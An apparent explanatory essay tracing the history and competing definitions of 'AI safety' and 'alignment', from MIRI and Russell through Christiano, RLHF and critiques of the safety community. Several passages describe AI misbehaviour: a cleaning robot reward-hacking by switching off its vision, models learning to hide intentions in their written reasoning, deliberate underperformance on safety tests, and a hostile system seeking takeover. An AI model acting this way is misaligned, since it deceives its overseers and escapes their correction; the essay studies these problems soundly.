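In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) considered a person who delegates work to a machine with different values and a limited range of perceptions and actions. This is a version of the employer's problem, to which Bostrom later compared the control problem. They proved that it is always possible to create the conditions that trust between the two requires. Their paper is listed in the contents of *Safe Learning Agents*, the record of a symposium held by AAAI, which later convened the sceptical panel at Asilomar.

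davidad found only 18 citations of the paper and could not say whether Russell had got the phrase from it. At another of the society's symposia, in 2004, researchers wrote about aligning an artificial agent's objectives with human utility. Several people may therefore have hit on the wording independently, and Russell may not have known where he first saw it.

### Why MIRI wanted a vaguer word

Bensinger's explanation of why MIRI changed the name has better support than his account of where the new one came from. He says that "Friendly AI research" had always meant the whole technical problem of making powerful AI safe and possible to direct, but that the name made it sound as if the only difficulty was giving the machine good values. MIRI therefore wanted a more neutral word that implied less, and left out Russell's "value" for the same reason. Yudkowsky also tended to use "values" for what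 humanity truly wants, which made it a confusing word for a machine's goals.

The agenda's contents support this. *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, by Soares and Fallenstein, is mostly about making machines reliable, with sections on decision theory and on how a machine should treat mathematical statements it cannot yet prove or disprove. It then discusses designs that tolerate mistakes. The section on how a machine could learn human values begins on page 9 and the closing discussion on page 10, so a name that referred only to values would have described about a tenth of the agenda.

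Krueger remembers the purpose differently, writing in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that people invented the term "alignment" for one hard technical problem, that of making an AI match its owner's wishes so well that the owner could safely delegate to it. This fits Russell's use of the word better than MIRI's. Bensinger regrets that MIRI failed to agree on a meaning with Russell, and that Christiano later meant something different again.

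Neutrality also had a practical attraction. In an online discussion of Russell's essay, a reader recommended "AI goal alignment problem" to MIRI as branding. The reader argued that a firm whose trading software rewrites its own code would like proof that the software's goal will still be to make money, and so might take an interest in research that it would ignore if the researchers talked about the fate of humanity. This was an outsider's suggestion and does not prove what MIRI intended, but it shows that someone saw the commercial appeal of "alignment" almost as soon as Russell had used the word.

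The agenda's later title can mislead anyone who tries to date these changes. In July 2016 MIRI renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* to distinguish it from a newer agenda. The original title, the first of any MIRI paper to include "aligning", also included "superintelligence".

### How "alignment" spread

By 2016 both Russell's phrase and MIRI's were appearing in technical papers. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues formally defined "the value alignment problem" as a game in which a person and a robot both score points according to what the person wants. At MIRI, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote about "AI alignment" in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), and asked how to keep the behaviour of learning systems in line with their operators' interests.

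Paul Christiano had been using a third term, "AI control", which was also the name of his blog. He says he switched to "AI alignment" in 2017 and renamed the blog because Bensinger and MIRI had proposed the word as a synonym for Bostrom's "control problem". davidad could date the renaming only to between 2016 and 2018, which is consistent with Christiano's account. Christiano kept his own narrower meaning, now usually called intent alignment, when he adopted the new term.

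Regular publications then made the word "alignment" familiar. Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of recent research, in April 2018, and the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss their work, took its name that July. Wikipedia's editors replaced "motivation control" with "alignment" in April 2020, and Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* came out that October. Krueger wrote in his 2021 doctoral thesis that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on existential risk from AI, but that "AI alignment" had become more popular.

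davidad concluded that nearly everyone who says "AI alignment" got the phrase at least partly from MIRI, including people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The evidence for this is good in Christiano's case, since he says so himself. It is weaker for Berkeley, where Russell's students could have learned "value alignment" from Russell. davidad's answer is that Russell never used the word consistently and later preferred "provably beneficial AI" and "the problem of control". Even so, Russell put his name to a paper that defined the value alignment problem two years after his essay, so MIRI was not the only route by which the word reached other researchers.

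Krueger adds a cause that has little to do with either. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could perform many tasks, but it only continued whatever text it received instead of following instructions. Someone who wanted the French for "apple" might have to type a short list of fruits with their translations and leave the last translation blank. Developers used alignment techniques to turn such models into products that followed instructions, and many AI researchers who had dismissed the subject began to use its vocabulary. Krueger writes that they used "alignment" to mean basically getting language models to do what people want.

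The word has since entered the mainstream of the field. *Alignment*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quotes a call for papers from AAAI, whose 2026 conference had a special track on AI alignment. According to the call, the goals and actions of increasingly capable systems had to match human values, as Russell had argued in 2014.

### "AI existential safety" and "AI notkilleveryoneism"

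Some people at first used "alignment" to avoid the broad meaning of "safety". A forum user reported that Yudkowsky and a colleague, Ben Pace, had been telling people to say "AI alignment" when they meant the control problem, because "AI safety" had come to include other ethical and security concerns. But James Miller, an economist at Smith College, preferred "AI safety" when teaching undergraduates because newcomers found it much clearer.

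Switching to "alignment" helped only for a while, because the meaning of that term broadened too. Krueger recently heard a researcher say that they did "alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarked that five years earlier the same person might have said the reverse.

"AI existential safety" was a more direct attempt to recover a narrow meaning. Krueger says people popularised it specifically to counter the dilution of "AI safety". The name was established by 2023, when Burden used it for the field whose history he was writing. Christiano thought the two names could sensibly coexist, with "AI safety" for reducing any harm from AI and "AI existential safety" for preventing existential catastrophes.

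People who want to restore an original narrow meaning have a better case for "safety" than for "alignment". Hibbard and Yampolskiy were both writing about extremely powerful machines when they used "AI safety", although engineers had earlier called AI "safe" in a broader sense. When a forum user wrote that the goal of "alignment" had been to stop AI from killing everyone, Christiano replied that the word had never meant this. Russell had meant matching a machine's objective to human values, and MIRI had meant a machine that reliably pursued beneficial goals. Either would require much more of a machine than not killing people. The user conceded that "alignment" had never referred only to existential risk, but maintained that most discussion of it on the forum had been about that.

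In the same exchange, Christiano mentioned a "recent amusing proposal" to use "AI notkilleveryoneism", without saying who had made it. He was sympathetic to it as a name for one part of existential safety, reducing the risk that an AI deliberately kills everyone. It would not cover existential catastrophes that leave survivors, such as a permanent dictatorship. The name is hard to misunderstand, but it would seem too informal in a grant application. Christiano usually describes the goal in a longer phrase, such as working out how to build an AI that won't deliberately kill people. He keeps short words like "alignment" and "robustness" for the technical problems he thinks are relevant to that goal.

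## How technical papers changed what "safety" and "alignment" mean

### A letter that both sides could sign

In January 2015, people who feared superintelligence and people who thought the fear was exaggerated signed the same open letter about AI research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, circulated it at a conference in Puerto Rico. The institute's website dates the letter to October 2015, but Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk announced it on 11 January, when more than 70 people had signed.

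CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) describes the signatories as "AI scientists and AI safety researchers". Its examples of AI safety researchers are Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser, who all worked on superintelligence, while Russell is listed as a professor of AI. CSER, at least, still used "AI safety" to refer to a small group concerned mainly with superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), does not use that group's terms "safety", "alignment" or "superintelligence". It calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". Few AI researchers could object to that. The signers included Yudkowsky and Elon Musk, but also Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, and Oren Etzioni, who thought the press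 was giving a one-sided picture of AI's risks. The letter now has more than 11,000 signatures, but one can tell little from a signature about what the signer thought of superintelligence.

Superintelligence does appear in the research agenda that accompanied the letter. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, divided the work of making AI robust into four problems:

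- **Verification** is proving that a system has the properties its designers wrote down.
- **Validity** is making sure that those were the right properties to write down.
- **Security** is preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- **Control** is keeping people able to correct the system once it is running.

A robot vacuum cleaner illustrates the problem of validity. If it is told to clean up as much dirt as possible, it can empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt repeatedly. Proving that it follows this instruction would not help, because the instruction is wrong.

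The agenda then repeats the four headings for the long term, when AI might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Corrigibility and the possibility of an intelligence explosion both come under long-term control. Repeating the headings made superintelligence look like a harder case of problems that engineers already had with vacuum cleaners and cars. Russell and colleagues compared the long-term research to home insurance, which is worth buying even though a fire is unlikely.

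"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" put the word "aligning" in quotation marks and cited two MIRI papers for it. The paper argued that aligning machines with human values is difficult because nobody can write down everything people value. Even a complete copy of the law would not be enough, because legislators expect human readers to apply it flexibly and to share their background values. The paper suggested that machines might instead learn values by watching what people do.

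### Safety as the prevention of accidents

Eighteen months later, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave "AI safety" a meaning that did not depend on superintelligence. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) dealt with accidents, which it defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. It illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

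| Problem | How the robot might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster. |
| Reward hacking | Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it switches off its own vision. |
| Scalable oversight | People cannot check every decision, and it throws out a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers. |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket. |
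| Distributional shift | It cleans a factory with methods it learned in an office, where they were safe. |

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) groups five problems by their cause. Side effects and reward hacking happen because the designers specified the wrong objective. Scalable oversight matters when designers can recognise good behaviour but can't practically check it often. In the other two problems, safe exploration and distributional shift, the objective is right, but harm comes from how the system learns or from situations that differ from its training.

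The discussion of side effects shows why these were research problems and not just a list of things to avoid. Designers can punish the robot for breaking a vase, but they cannot list everything it might break. Amodei and colleagues considered several general remedies and found a fault in each:

- The designers could penalise every change to the room. The robot would then try to stop other people, and even natural processes, from changing anything.
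- They could compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box.
- They could penalise the robot for having influence, measured by how precisely its actions control what happens next. A button that cuts off power to a million homes has only two settings, so it counts as a single bit of influence, the same as a light switch. The robot might also smash a vase now in order to lose the power to smash it later.

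Soares and colleagues had treated the shut-down button similarly, testing one obvious solution after another. But a laboratory could build a small simulated room and try these remedies right away, and the paper proposed experiments for each problem.

Amodei and colleagues explicitly set superintelligence aside, writing that researchers could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios, which could lead to imprecise speculation. They listed MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and called some of MIRI's work more philosophical than their own.

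This decision about where to start does not show that the six thought superintelligence was harmless. One of them, Paul Christiano, had attended MIRI's mathematics workshop in 2012. They cited work on the shut-down problem and expected their own research to help with both short-term and long-term risks. The paper therefore only partly supports Krueger's view that people worried about extinction broadened "AI safety" to gain legitimacy. The paper's stated reason for starting there is that the problems were ready for experiments, which would be a good reason even for someone who did not care about legitimacy.

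*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) broadened "AI safety" to cover any machine-learning system, however limited, but narrowed it to accidents. It listed privacy, fairness, security and deliberate abuse separately as related problems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the original paper's five accident-related problems with real cases and found that the framework left out important parts of what had gone wrong.

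### Alignment becomes a product problem

"Alignment" kept its connection with superintelligence for longer, and lost it mainly because of language models. Unlike the cleaning robot, which acts on the world for its owner, a language model only produces text. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) extended the idea of misalignment to language models. It traced deception, manipulation and harmful content to designers accidentally specifying the wrong thing, for example by choosing unsuitable training data.

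The same year, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a paper on OpenAI's programming model Codex, gave a definition of misalignment that researchers could test. Under this definition, a model is misaligned with its user's intent if it can produce what the user wants but produces something else. For example, a model that can write correct code is misaligned if it continues a file full of mistakes with more mistakes because that is how such files usually continue. GPT-3 had the same fault, since it could translate a word but only did so when given a cleverly arranged prompt.

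Developers also needed to describe the behavior they wanted. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) proposed that an aligned AI should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". The paper recommended these criteria partly because they are simple and memorable, but acknowledged that they can conflict, as when a user asks for help with something harmful.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned this into a method for making a product. They worked at OpenAI, and Christiano and Jan Leike were among them. They called GPT-3's training objective "misaligned" because predicting the next word on a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They retrained GPT-3 in three steps:

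1. Contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different answers to the same prompt. From rankings on about 33,000 prompts, the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The original model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it so that its answers scored higher with the reward model.

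Contractors preferred the answers of a retrained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred the retrained one 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, the retrained models' answers contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When instructed to be respectful, the retrained models produced about a quarter fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but they showed no significant improvement on two tests for social bias.

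Companies took up the word "alignment" because a modest amount of human feedback did more for users than making the model a hundred times larger. The retrained model did worse on some standard language tests, a loss that Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax." They reduced it by mixing some of the original next-word training into the third step.

They also claimed only to have aligned the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their 40 contractors and themselves, and not to "human values". This is a much smaller ambition than Yudkowsky's or Russell's. Ratings also measure only the answers, so a model whose goal was to help and one that merely behaved that way could receive the same score. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) raises the possibility that its own models are aligned only "on the surface".

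### Intent, outcome and value alignment

Meanwhile, people who worked on more powerful machines were using at least three of their own definitions of alignment. One was based on what a machine is trying to do, another on what happens when it runs, and a third on what its objective contains.

Intent alignment requires only that the machine try to do what its operator wants. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges. Christiano calls the assistant aligned because it was trying to get what the operator wanted, despite its mistake. Learning that the operator prefers oranges would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned.

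His best reason for such a narrow definition is that it isolates one urgent problem. A powerful machine that isn't trying to help poses a different danger from one that tries but makes mistakes, and he expected the two to need different techniques. Working out what is right, or what people really want, is a separate problem that needs its own name. He admitted that "trying" is hard to define for a machine. The task a system was trained on does not determine what it is trying to do. Evolution selected people for having children, yet people pursue many other things.

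Yudkowsky used "AI alignment" to mean outcome alignment, the whole problem of developing advanced machines "such that running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The best reason for this definition is that good outcomes are the point of the work, and a well-meaning machine could still destroy a city by mistake. Like Russell, Yudkowsky thought that safety should be part of building the machine and not a separate subject.

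Value alignment, in Russell's sense, requires a machine's objective to match human values. The case for it is strongest for machines that act on their own in many areas of life, because they will constantly face situations that nobody gave them instructions for, and their objectives will determine what they do. A translation program only needs to translate on request, but people who give a machine control of a company or an army need to know what it will do when no instruction applies.

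Christiano called the outcome definition "absolutely terrible" because almost everyone in AI believes their work will help produce good outcomes, so almost any work could count as alignment, including AI ethics and research to make models more capable. Deciding what belongs in the field would require agreement about politics, morality and the future of technology. He thought researchers should define the problem they want to work on, then argue separately that it matters most. In his view, people who define alignment as whatever matters have no right to complain when others use the word for something else.

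Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who suggested the names "intent alignment" and "outcome alignment" for the two senses, replied that people would need to invent a word for the outcome sense if they did not have one. He thought an exact technical concept can be a poor substitute for what people want, and that researchers may then solve the substitute instead. In his view, this danger was growing as superintelligence came closer, and a tidy concept was less necessary to persuade people that the subject mattered, because the public was already worried. He saw nothing odd in using "aligned" for more than intentions, since countries can be aligned because of their circumstances, and engine parts can be aligned without wanting anything.

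Christiano has the better argument about definitions, because a term for a field of research has to exclude something and Yudkowsky's wording excludes very little. Bensinger's own usage is narrower. He normally means AI research that makes it possible to do ambitious things safely with very capable AI, which leaves out most work on fairness and capabilities. But Bensinger's warning is still good, because a researcher can completely solve Christiano's problem and the result can still be a catastrophe.

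### Four cases

The table applies each definition to four systems. "Human values" here means the values of people in general and not those of one owner.

| System | Intent alignment | Outcome alignment | Value alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A well-meaning but incompetent assistant | Aligned | Not aligned if its mistakes do serious harm | Aligned if it has the right aims and fails to achieve them, but not if it is wrong about what people value |
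| A hostile system that is unable to do harm | Not aligned | Aligned if it also does useful work | Not aligned |
| A system that faithfully serves a malicious owner | Aligned | Not aligned | Not aligned |
| A raw text predictor | Not aligned, or the question does not apply | Depends on how people use it | Not aligned |

The researchers disagree most clearly about the hostile system. Bensinger would call it alignment research to make a machine too limited to carry out a plan to kill people, so that it has to cooperate, although he is not optimistic about this method. When a forum user objected that it was strange to call a machine aligned while it wanted to murder everyone, Bensinger answered that many political alliances are like that. He would be less inclined to count cutting the machine off from the internet, because that changes its surroundings and not the machine. Christiano's definition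 excludes both methods. For him, alignment means avoiding a conflict of aims in the first place, which is one approach to Bostrom's control problem, while a secure box is another.

A malicious owner is the most serious problem for intent alignment, because a machine that perfectly obeys a dictator meets Christiano's definition. Christiano could reply that people have always had to stop tyrants from using powerful tools, and that this is a job for laws and politics. That is a fair division of labour, but it means that solving alignment in his sense would not by itself make powerful AI safe.

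A raw text predictor, such as GPT-3 before retraining, is harder to classify because it is neither helpful nor hostile. Christiano noted that the idea of alignment stops making sense for a system too limited to recognise or communicate with its operator. GPT-3 was more capable than that, and by the Codex paper's test it was misaligned whenever it could have done what the user wanted but did something else. The same word describes the hostile system, which would kill people if it could, but here it means only that the program is awkward to use.

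### Whether AI safety covers every harm

Researchers disagree about which harms "safety" covers. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the broadest answer, which they call the Safety Conception. On this view, research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They contrast it with the Catastrophic Conception, which limits the field mainly to disasters caused by future systems, and the Engineering Conception, which makes it a branch of safety engineering.

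They accept that many researchers would endorse the Safety Conception if someone asked them. But the same researchers often talk and act as if only catastrophes counted, and treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. The two philosophers are therefore recommending a definition, not just reporting one. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain why its typical projects belong together, and using it should help to reduce harm.
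2. The aim of reducing harm explains what a philosopher writing about power-seeking machines has in common with an engineer who detects unusual inputs.
3. The Catastrophic Conception leaves out bias, misinformation and privacy, and so gives those harms less money and less of a voice in policy.
4. The Engineering Conception leaves out work that does not use engineering methods, such as Bostrom's theses or proposals for licensing powerful models.
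5. The Safety Conception is therefore the best of the three, and researchers on social and catastrophic harms should work more closely together.

The definition is broad, but it excludes research that doesn't aim to reduce harm. This can include work on whether anyone has the right to use AI to govern people, or on how AI could help people flourish. The definition also classifies research by its aim rather than its results, which avoids part of Christiano's objection to outcome alignment, because people can know a project's aim without predicting the future.

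The third step is the weakest. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give a plausible reason to think that a field's boundaries affect who gets money and whom governments consult, but they do not measure whether a broader field would prevent more harm. A small field devoted to one problem might do more about it than one part of a larger field would. Christiano's suggestion of using "AI safety" for all harms and "AI existential safety" for the worst would preserve both the broad field and the narrow one, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject any separate discipline for existential risks, whatever its name.

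They also cite Amodei and colleagues' "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) as support for something like the Safety Conception. This reads the paper too broadly, because it covers only accidents and puts fairness and privacy outside its subject.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, draw the boundary closer to where the 2016 paper put it. They use "AI safety" for preventing unintended harm and "AI security" for resisting deliberate attacks on an AI system. They illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob. If noise on the line might change the message, Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob recalculates to check for errors. But an attacker, Eve, can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key to detect Eve's changes.

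Distinguishing safety from security helps in choosing tools and deciding which experts to hire. A self-driving car may drive well but be easy to hack, and a medical system may keep its data secret but give biased advice. Lin and colleagues recognise that the two interact, since a hacked car can crash.

Two of the cases in the table do not fit their scheme well. The hostile system is an accident from its designers' point of view, so it belongs to safety. But it may look for weaknesses as Eve does, and methods that work against random errors would fail against it. Russell and colleagues had already put this problem under long-term security, as a defence against attacks from "within" a system. The malicious owner fits neither definition, because the harm is intended, but an owner who uses a machine exactly as designed is not attacking it.

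### Three aims under one word

The most systematic recent account of "alignment" came out at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, ask of each use of the word what someone wants to align, and to what. They find three main answers:

- **Task Reliability** aligns a system's measurable behaviour with its developers' intentions. The work of Ouyang and colleagues belongs here.
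- **Social Judiciousness** aligns a system, together with the people and institutions that use it, with some standard of what is good for society.
- **Takeover Avoidance** aligns whatever a future, very powerful machine is working towards, so that the machine does not take control from people.

An earlier forum post, *The Problem With the Word ‘Alignment’*, had argued that talk of a single alignment problem mixed up several technical and social problems. Jha and colleagues make the stronger claim that the aims compete. For example, a recommendation system that maximises clicks may succeed at Task Reliability by doing what its developers intended, but fail at Social Judiciousness because it makes its users addicted or more extreme.

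Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. People worried about misinformation want to reduce it, but people worried about takeover may object unless other precautions are also taken, because a model with a more accurate picture of the world and its own situation would be better at deceiving its overseers.

They conclude that no single ideal of alignment can unite the three aims, because some actions promote one and damage another. This does not follow. A drug can help a patient's heart and damage the liver, but doctors still use a single idea of health to decide whether the drug is worth taking. Conflicts between the aims mean that people have to weigh them, but a single ideal could still guide the weighing.

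### Labels or research choices

Two laboratories might agree on all the facts and want the same results, but use different definitions. If they would still run the same experiments, their dispute is only about labels.

The argument over instruction-following mostly doesn't matter by this test, because engineers who want a useful assistant will train the model to follow instructions either way. Some forum users say that this training improves the model's capabilities and is not alignment at all. Christiano would call it capability work if the model does not yet understand the instructions, and alignment work if the model understands them but does not follow them.

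Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can train them to keep anything objectionable out of it. This makes the product more acceptable to users. But Jha and colleagues cite research suggesting that it can also teach a model to hide its intentions, so researchers who rely on the written reasoning to detect dangerous plans may want developers not to train that reasoning.

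However, their different beliefs about the danger explain most of this, much more than the word does. Jha and colleagues make a similar point in reply to the objection that such disputes are only about values. They argue that almost nobody wants machines to take over, so people who give takeover a low priority must think it implausible. But those people might instead think that takeover is likely but impossible to prevent, or that work on preventing it is already well funded. If the disagreement is about facts, better vocabulary will make it clearer but won't settle it.

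Definitions matter more when someone has to act on a word without knowing what the speaker believes. The European Union's AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent" and calls for appropriate technical methods for evaluating models, but its discussion of audits does not distinguish the three aims. An auditor could therefore test a model for demographic bias when the official who ordered the audit was worried that the model could copy itself to other computers, or the reverse. Those tests need different skills and equipment. Foundations that announce grants for "alignment" and conference organisers who choose reviewers face the same difficulty.

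David Krueger worries most about people who hear that a model is "aligned" and relax. *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* points out that this usually means only that its developers think it is aligned. Krueger calls the separate problem of telling whether a model is aligned "assurance", and he thinks it may be much harder than alignment itself. Developers train a model by trial and error, as people train a dog with treats, and cannot read its aims afterwards. The word "aligned" also suggests a yes-or-no property, although every existing model sometimes misbehaves and nobody knows how much misbehaviour is acceptable in a very powerful one.

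Krueger adds that success with current models may not carry over to superintelligence, particularly if AI systems design their successors. Even a solution that did carry over would leave open whose wishes the machines should serve, and companies might align them with profit. These are good reasons to ask anyone who calls a model aligned what they mean and how they know. The meaning shifts easily, even between Krueger and Christiano. Krueger describes an intent-aligned AI as one that "behaves as intended", while Christiano's incompetent assistant counts as aligned even though it doesn't behave as anyone intended.

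Krueger also says all these confusions make the situation seem better than it is. That is too strong, because loose use can also exaggerate danger. When Ouyang and colleagues called next-word prediction "misaligned", they meant it was the wrong objective for a helpful assistant, but a reader who knew the word from Yudkowsky might imagine a machine with hostile plans. Krueger offers no evidence about how often readers draw either conclusion.

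Researchers could measure some of the conflicts that have so far only been debated. Jha and colleagues propose testing how often reducing hallucination also makes a model better at scheming, and whether models that better understand their situation are more able to deliberately underperform on safety tests. A laboratory could pursue accuracy without worrying about this conflict if the effects were negligible, but if they were large, a developer who reported that a model had become "more aligned" because it made fewer things up could be describing a model that was also harder to oversee.

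## Interview studies and critical histories of the community

In April 2024 a special issue of the online journal *First Monday* included two studies of the people behind this vocabulary. One describes how the AI safety community recruits and persuades, and the other examines where its ideas came from. The issue's editors, Burrell and Metcalf (2024), argued in *Naming power* that the power, wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what researchers can say in mainstream computer science publications. That may be why critics published in a journal outside computer science. Given the editors' strong views, the issue is unlikely to include a defence of the community.

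### How the community recruits and persuades

Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues at Princeton University wrote the first study, "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety". They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls their work an ethnography because they observed the community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions.

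Ahmed and colleagues trace the origins of three ideas that brought the groups together. Roughly, effective altruism is a way of choosing which problems to work on, existential risk is a class of problems, and AI safety is a field devoted to one of them. Money also helped bring the groups together, and in 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for many of the community's projects through the FTX Future Fund. The fund closed after his exchange went bankrupt, but Ahmed and colleagues found the community still thriving.

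They describe four channels through which the ideas spread:

- **Online communities and career advice.** In their invented example, a computer science student reads *Superintelligence* in a student group, finds the web forums, and takes a job building language models in order to reduce the risks. A real source of such advice is 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that recommends careers according to how much good they do.
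- **Forecasting.** On the website Metaculus, people estimate the probability of future events, including advances in AI.
- **Research papers.** Members post and discuss technical work on their own forums. Christiano's definition of intent alignment, for example, reached many researchers as an online post.
- **Prizes.** Metaculus offered $50,000 in a 2020 tournament on AI progress.

The tournament shows that these channels can work against each other, because its prize encouraged people to think about AI but discouraged them from sharing their best ideas. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) reports that the first round attracted very few forecasts, so the organisers began to require at least three comments from each participant. But explaining a good forecast helped competitors win the money. One of the site's ten best forecasters admitted to commenting less for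 this reason, particularly in tournaments with cash rewards.

Researchers can use this kind of observation to show that the channels exist and that the same people use several of them, but not how many minds the channels change. The student in the example might have worried about AI before joining the group, in which case the forums brought together people who already agreed. To distinguish persuasion from self-selection, a researcher could follow applicants to a training programme for several years and compare those it narrowly accepted with those it narrowly rejected.

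Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel communities, such as AI ethics, in any depth. Without a comparison, it is hard to tell which of their findings are unusual. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* highlights close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on reputation, all of which exist in most academic fields.

According to the study's abstract, members' jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations ensure their continued influence on global debate. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, was more doubtful. A group of US senators had just published a plan for AI that drew headlines for its emphasis on innovation but also had a section on guarding against risks. Frazier took that section as a sign that the community mattered politically, although the plan was not legislation.

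In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) calls AI safety a "boundary object", something that lets different groups cooperate on a loose common understanding although they define it differently. In the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights, safety included protection from discrimination, whereas in a 2024 Californian bill it mainly meant preventing mass casualties and huge financial losses. If Wang is right, officials can adopt the community's word without its beliefs, so the frequent appearance of "safety" in government documents is poor evidence of the community's influence.

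Ahmed has since gone further than the abstract does. The notes to a podcast, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, summarise her view that the community sustains itself by reproducing its own sense of urgency, and that much of this urgency comes from American fear of China. That fear is present in arguments for building AGI quickly, but it is a poor explanation of the original concern, because the arguments of Good, Omohundro and Bostrom do not depend on which country builds the machine.

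### Insiders on their own insularity

Members of the community make some of the same criticisms. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 AI safety experts, held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked what might go wrong with AI, what research would help most, and whether the community had made any big mistakes. The mistakes they named included being too insular. People rarely invent faults in their own group, so this is good evidence that the fault exists, though 17 interviews cannot show how common the opinion is.

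The sample also had a large gap because nobody from MIRI was available for an interview, as *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* acknowledges. Many of the experts criticised MIRI, so the study records their criticism without a reply from MIRI. The interviewer also changed the questions during the study in response to the experts' suggestions.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* (2026) examines the history of the AI safety community's insularity. Researchers who worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world outside the universities. This freed them from academia's "baggage", but they may also have lost some of its strengths. In the article, David Krueger uses the words "very fringe", and the AI researcher Naomi Saphra draws a comparison with religion. Young people have not been deterred, and applications to MATS, a programme that trains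 newcomers to do alignment research, have grown.

The separation began partly as exclusion. Leading AI researchers were sceptical of the subject, as the Asilomar panel showed in 2009, so those who took it seriously reasonably looked for a hearing elsewhere. Other AI research also moved out of the universities. Transformer points out that training a language model once took only a handful of processors, so a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough behind GPT, but OpenAI made it in 2018.

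The community may have lost critics who had no reason to be polite. A forum post can attract sharp comments within an hour, but mostly from readers who accept the forum's assumptions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes a code of conduct as a remedy, including public sharing of research materials and explicit records of what testers found when they attacked a system. Outsiders could then check an experiment without knowing anyone involved. The code would help much less with arguments about machines that do not exist yet, because they have no research materials to share.

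There may be a political downside as well. After a violent attack in 2026, which the campaign group PauseAI condemned, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggested that the violence might have been foreseeable, because a technical community had warned of the danger before building a broad coalition that could turn people's fear and anger into ordinary politics. One attack is very little evidence for this claim.

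### The TESCREAL argument

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres wrote the second *First Monday* study, "The TESCREAL Bundle". Torres, a philosopher, spent years in the longtermist movement before turning against it, and so knows its people and texts well but also writes as an opponent. According to Jaiswal's (2025) summary, also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the study draws on writings by leading figures in the pursuit of AGI, journalists' investigations of projects and money, and existing scholarship on eugenics and transhumanism.

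The acronym stands for seven movements or beliefs.

| Name | Central idea |
|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to radically improve the human body and mind. |
| Extropianism | An early organised form of transhumanism, prominent in the 1990s. |
| Singularitarianism | Superhuman AI is coming and will transform the world, probably through an intelligence explosion. |
| Cosmism | People or their successors should settle space and re-engineer the universe. |
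| Rationalism | People can learn to reason and decide better; Yudkowsky founded this community. |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and reason to do the most good they can. |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. |

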